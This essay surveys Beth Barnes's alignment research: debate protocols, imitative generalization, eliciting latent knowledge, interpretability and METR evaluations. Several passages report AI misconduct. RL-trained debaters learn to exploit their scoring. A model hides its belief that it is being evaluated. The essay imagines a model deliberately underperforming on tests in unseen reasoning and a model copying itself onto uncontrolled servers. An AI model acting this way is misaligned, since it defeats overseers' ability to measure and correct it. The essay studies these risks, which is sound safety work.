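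Both points seem right. The protocol prevents a liar from winning, at least in theory, but a supervisor who wants to know what a model knows also loses something when true answers fail. How much the supervisor loses depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which the theorem doesn't address. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and keep debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The physics trees fit neither category well, because they were ordinary-language arguments in which nearly every step mattered.

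In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train models this way. They used reinforcement learning on long-context reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and chose rewards to match the theory. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the strategies that are best in theory and those that gradient-based training can find. This failure differs from the one Barnes described, and it would matter even if every honest argument were stable.

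### Ruling out fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob calculates how easily errors in her answers could overturn the conclusion. If the argument is too fragile, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, so he never has to know which sub-claim is false. They continue until a human can judge.

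Their example is a claim that most of the papers in a field support some statistical assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support it. If most of the papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so she has wrongly counted at least 17 of her 66. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and have about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a mistake. But if Alice says that only 50 support the assumption, a single mistake would overturn her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the new rules, he can object that her argument is fragile and win.

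The measure of fragility, fractional block sensitivity, is equivalent to the ρ of the earlier protocol. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights under this condition, and Bob picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights.

| Alice's argument | Weight on each sub-claim she relies on | Sensitivity |
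|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 1/17 | about 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 |
| All of n steps are true, and all are needed | 1 | n |

If the sensitivity is at most ρ at every split and there are d levels of splits, one debate has at least a 1 in ρ^d chance of catching a lie. For example, three levels of 99-way splits make a tree with 970,299 leaves. If ρ is 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in that tree, and 300 debates catch it more than 99% of the time. Honesty is also the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does, while the earlier protocol's guarantee holds only on average.

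### A limit on what rules can do

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under their assumptions. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every leaf is a different question, telling a sound tree from an unsound one takes on the order of ρ^d human judgments, including any that Bob consults. This holds even for someone who can see the whole tree, has an honest Bob to help and can question Alice without limit.

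For a purely conjunctive tree, this means checking most of the leaves. A ten-level tree of two-way splits has a sensitivity of 2 at each split, so ρ^d is 1,024, the same as the number of leaves. A checker needs about 820 judgments to be right at least 90% of the time, whether or not the tree is sound. Rules for choosing a path can't reduce that number.

The new result supports Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion that judges can trust only arguments whose flaws random checks would find. It also makes that conclusion precise in terms of ρ^d, which is small when the tree has few levels or its splits are robust.

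It also supplies much of Barnes's unfinished proof that debaters with no idea where the flaw is achieve no more than one model plus random checks. Barnes was less sure that this holds for arguments that offer alternatives, but sensitivity covers those too. If a claim needs only one of five alternatives to hold, and Alice vouches for only one, Bob checks that one and the sensitivity is 1. The two results differ because Barnes was asking what debaters with limited computing time could establish, while Li and colleagues count human judgments.

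Their proof assumes that human judgment is a black box, so the only way to learn what a human would say about a leaf is to ask. Real debaters may have shortcuts. Barnes's 2025 comment gives the example of the primality test, where the debaters can use mathematical concepts to tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, without searching the proof leaf by leaf. A protocol that could show a judge when the debaters have such a shortcut might escape the limit, and would fulfil Barnes's second hope. Li and colleagues also suggest using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, but leave open how to do it. Even then, Barnes wrote, judges could trust only answers supported by an argument that humans can understand, and there may be no such argument for some of what models have learned.

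## What did Barnes think was worth pursuing after debate?

Barnes told Filan that obfuscated arguments made debate significantly less powerful than hoped, and that getting at everything a model knows would take "another piece". Debate handles knowledge that a model can lay out as steps, but does badly when the only support for that knowledge is that a rule of thumb has worked before.

### Knowledge that rests on experience

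Suppose two debaters disagree about how to approach a physics problem. One says an argument from the conservation of energy is more likely to give the right answer than one that adds up the forces. This debater has no proof, but has tried many problems, and energy worked better. The other has also tried many problems and says forces worked better.

In principle, the debaters could settle this as they would the dispute about prime numbers, by splitting the training data until they disagree about a single example. But neither remembers the examples, because a model that learns efficiently keeps the rule of thumb and discards the record of when it worked. Both would be guessing at every split, so the judge would have to go back through all the training data every time a debate depended on such a rule.

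Filan pointed out that people, including Filan's own father, argue like this too. Barnes thought models might do somewhat better than people, because debate would reward them for reasoning in ways they can explain. People may forget their reasons only because remembering them was never very useful. Even so, Barnes wanted a way to check such claims that demanded less of the debaters.

### Imitative generalization

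Christiano's idea for filling the gap was imitative generalization, also called "learning the prior". Developers go through the data once and produce a body of knowledge, z, that people can consult. When a later debate depends on whether to trust energy or forces, the judge checks z. In the simplest version, z is a very long text that might contain physical constants, principles for understanding history, and other things people accept because they fit the data rather than because anything explains them.

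Barnes's 2021 post, *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, describes the procedure, which starts with one set of questions that have known answers and another that people can't yet answer.

1. People judge how plausible a candidate z is before they consider the data. This is prior(z).
2. Assuming that z is right, people judge how likely each known answer y is, given its question x. This is L(y | x, z).
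3. Developers search for the z with the highest score, where the sum runs over all the known answers: log prior(z) + Σ log L(y | x, z).
4. People use the winning z to answer the new questions.
5. Developers train a model on those answers.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the score follows Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence. A single z can include uncertain beliefs, so choosing one doesn't require being certain of one theory.

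People can't judge every candidate, so models learn to imitate their judgments in steps 1 and 2. As the search reaches new kinds of z, the developers collect more human judgments and retrain these models. People compare pairs of candidates, which is easier than giving probabilities. If z is too long to read, debate or amplification can help people use it.

### Why huskies might need snow

Barnes's example is a set of dog photos in which every husky stands on snow. The people labelling the photos know what dogs are but don't know the breeds. An image classifier might learn that a husky is a wolf-like dog, or a picture with a lot of white pixels. Both rules fit the training photos, but the second fails on a husky standing on grass.

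In this example, z is a guidebook for labelling dogs, and the numbers are invented. There are ten husky photos, and people using either rule give each correct label a 90% chance. The two rules do equally well on the other breeds, so we can leave those out. Before looking at the data, people think the wolf-like rule has a 1 in 100 chance of being right, and the snow rule a 1 in 100,000 chance.

| Rule for "husky" | Log prior | Log likelihood of ten labels | Score |
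|---|---|---|---|
| A fluffy, wolf-like dog | −4.6 | −1.1 | −5.7 |
| A picture with snow in it | −11.5 | −1.1 | −12.6 |

Both rules fit the data, so the choice between them depends on the human prior, which favors the wolf-like rule. People then use that rule to label the photos of huskies on grass, and a model learns from those labels. The model doesn't have to generalize from snow to grass, because people have already done so.

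Enough data can also outweigh the prior. If the snow rule gave the correct label a 90% chance on some further photos and the wolf-like rule gave it only 30%, each photo would favour the snow rule by three to one, and seven photos would outweigh the thousand-to-one prior. This matters because human intuition is often poor, as the physics puzzles in the debate experiments showed. But if the data favour neither rule, the answer depends on the human prior, even when that prior is mistaken.

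Barnes's larger worry was about models that reason about their own training. Some of the labels people provide will be wrong, so a model that predicts what the labellers will write can score better in ordinary training than one that honestly describes the world. Nobody knows how the higher-scoring model will behave on questions that people can't check. Imitative generalization is meant to avoid this problem by using machine learning only to imitate people on the kinds of examples the model was trained on.

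### What stood in the way

Barnes told Filan that they did not have "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work". The post calls the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

One obstacle is finding a good guidebook. Developers train neural networks by calculating which small change to each weight would improve the result, but they can't do this with a guidebook's sentences. Barnes suggested having people demonstrate how to improve a guidebook and training a model to imitate them, but did not know whether such shortcuts would stop the method from working.

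A second obstacle is that some knowledge may not be expressible in words. Even teaching someone to recognise a dog breed is harder with words than with a few pictures, and diagrams would help only because people are good at seeing. It is much less clear how to help a person use what AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, has learned about protein folding.

The third is a guidebook whose only instruction is to copy the answers of a particular large neural network. It fits the training data perfectly, but people then have to trust the network on new questions, which is what they were trying to avoid. The human prior has to penalize this guidebook enough that any z that reveals more of the network's knowledge scores higher. Barnes thought this seemed "sort of doable", but found it very confusing.

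### Why this led to interpretability

Barnes's alternative to a long text was a neural network with notes attached, such as a note that neuron 327 detects dog ears. The search would adjust the network and the notes together. People would judge whether the annotated network was plausible, then use it to label photos.

If a blind person were labelling the dogs, a text-only guidebook would have to explain how to find edges and shapes from the numerical value of each pixel. With an annotated network, the person could read off that the detectors for pointy ears, a tail and a fluffy coat are all active. They would need to understand only how these results fit together, because the network does the low-level vision.

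The notes have to be true, and the likelihood and the prior penalize different mistakes. If a note describes an ear detector as a boat detector, people who rely on it will label dogs wrongly, and the likelihood will fall. But if a note describes the snow detector as a husky detector, people will still label every training photo correctly, so the likelihood won't fall. Only the prior can penalize this mistake, when someone notices that the supposed husky detector takes no input from the ears, tail or coat.

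Imitative generalization is close to an idea from Chris Olah, a researcher known for working out what individual parts of neural networks do. In Olah's "microscope AI", people train a model, study what it has learned and use that knowledge themselves instead of running the model to make decisions. They don't have to deploy anything that acts like an agent, and they can inspect each piece of knowledge before relying on it. Microscope AI extracts knowledge people can understand from a finished network, while imitative generalization searches for it directly. Both fail if no such knowledge exists for a given network.

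There was a small precedent in OpenAI's Microscope, a collection of visualisations of the neurons in several image models. The team that built it learned a lot from it about telling dog breeds apart.

Barnes also wanted more interpretability for reasons that did not depend on this scheme. There may be a period when a model is smart enough to think about deceiving people but not yet good enough to get away with it. Hiding the thought from someone who can inspect the model's internals should be harder than hiding the behaviour, so better tools would make that period longer. Even crude tools might show that a model is thinking about something it shouldn't be, or planning when nobody intended it to.

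The researcher Richard Ngo had suggested that people might one day remove the parts of a model that make it pursue goals and keep the parts that hold its knowledge of the world. Barnes compared this to frontal lobotomies, which seem to leave patients passive but with most of their knowledge intact.

### What became of the idea

In December 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report that gave the wider problem its usual name. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the system may know the diamond is gone even though the picture looks fine. Developers who train the system to answer questions may get one that reports what it knows, or one that reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Both give the right answer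 in every case people can check.

Barnes had already warned in her post that models might give human-like answers even when they knew better ones. The 2021 report also argued that debate and amplification might not close the gap, because training can produce knowledge that people can't reach by explicit reasoning, even with a lot of help.

Interpretability researchers have since made progress on a narrower version of the problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from that description, with higher rewards for more accurate reconstructions. While testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did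 not say so, and they supported these findings with other methods.

Like z, these descriptions are scored on how well a reader can recover something from them. But the reader is another copy of the model, and nothing in the training rewards descriptions for being true or making sense to people. In Barnes's terms, the method has a likelihood but no human prior. A more direct approach, introduced on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in April 2026, trains a model to report behaviours it picked up during fine-tuning.

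Some interpretability teams have moved away from the more ambitious goal of a complete, readable account of a network. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has gone better than explaining the mechanisms, though the team doesn't consider such tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

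Some researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, an older image model, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, make 99–100% of them easy to interpret. If this holds up, writing the notes for an annotated network looks much more feasible, though people would still have to combine millions of notes to answer a question the network wasn't built to answer.

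Barnes may have since become less enthusiastic about interpretability. A June 2025 interview with Barnes on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, has a chapter headed "Overrated: Interpretability research". Barnes also said it was a shame that Anthropic had not done its interpretability work on open models that others could examine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since released their code and trained versions of their tool for popular open models.

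### Judges and their values

Barnes's other recommendation in 2021 was to practise getting people to follow instructions, because any of these methods might need a large number of judges who carefully follow fairly complicated ones. Barnes suggested running several rounds in which people follow instructions while something tries to talk them out of it, to learn what training and monitoring they need.

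What the judges value also matters. Barnes and colleagues first asked judges which claims were true, but ran into claims like "the king of France is bald", which is hard to call true or false because France has no king. They switched to asking which answer was better. An honest debater could then beat an overconfident rival by answering "probably this, but possibly that". The change also brought in ethics, since one answer can be better than another because of what people will do with it.

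Barnes recalled an example from American student debating, in which a team argued that the judges should favour its answer because this would make debating more fun, which would benefit students. Filan asked why judges couldn't just pick the answer that corresponds more closely to reality. Barnes replied that this rule wouldn't help with questions about what someone should do, and that an accurate answer can still be unhelpful. Filan, who was born and raised in Australia but lives in the United States, gave an example of an unhelpful answer. If someone asks whether Filan is Australian because they want to know where Filan lives, "yes" is true but misleading.

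If judges' values affect the result, developers need to know whose values to use. Barnes wondered whether people who disagree about particular moral questions agree more about how to reason about them, or about whom to trust. Proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI system would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, seem to assume that almost everyone would trust the results of more thought. Barnes wasn't sure of this, because some people might say they should first lock in their faith so that no argument can corrupt it. But evidence that people do converge could make rival groups less anxious to build powerful AI first.

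Barnes later helped survey people about how much they trusted different ways of reflecting on such questions. In a second AXRP interview with Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (July 2024), Barnes mentioned this work as an example of how badly people can misunderstand survey questions. People who seem to disagree about ethics may only have read the question differently.

### From theory to measurement

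Filan asked how many more ideas as big as imitative generalization the programme would need, and Barnes guessed not many. Barnes found it plausible that debate or amplification, together with imitative generalization, covered all the ways of knowing things, but said there could easily be something else. Even so, Barnes had no working solution to the problem they had just described.

Filan also asked how the research might do harm. Barnes worried that the methods might prove impractical even if the theory and the human experiments looked good, in which case researchers should have spent the time making real systems a little safer, one problem at a time. Worse, people might discover a flaw in a method only after using it to build a very powerful system. Barnes also suggested that an apparent solution could make people more eager to build such systems, but called this speculative and did not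 really believe it.

At the time, Barnes was doing general safety strategy work at OpenAI and running a few small experiments related to imitative generalization. Barnes later founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, so that dangerous abilities don't surprise the world. Its researchers start with a way a model could cause a catastrophe, such as copying itself onto computers nobody controls. They work out what the model would have to do, such as finding and paying for servers, and turn those steps into test tasks. Barnes told Filan in 2024 that it is hard to identify the one underlying ability that holds a model back, so METR tests whole tasks.

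Hidden knowledge is a problem for these tests too. In 2025, Barnes described a scenario in which a model recognises a METR test during reasoning nobody can see and deliberately does a mediocre job. Its result would look the same as a truly mediocre model's. Barnes thought this unlikely at the time, and took some comfort that models still reasoned poorly except "out loud in English", where people can read it, but thought this might not last. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as one reason for monitoring models' internal activity directly.
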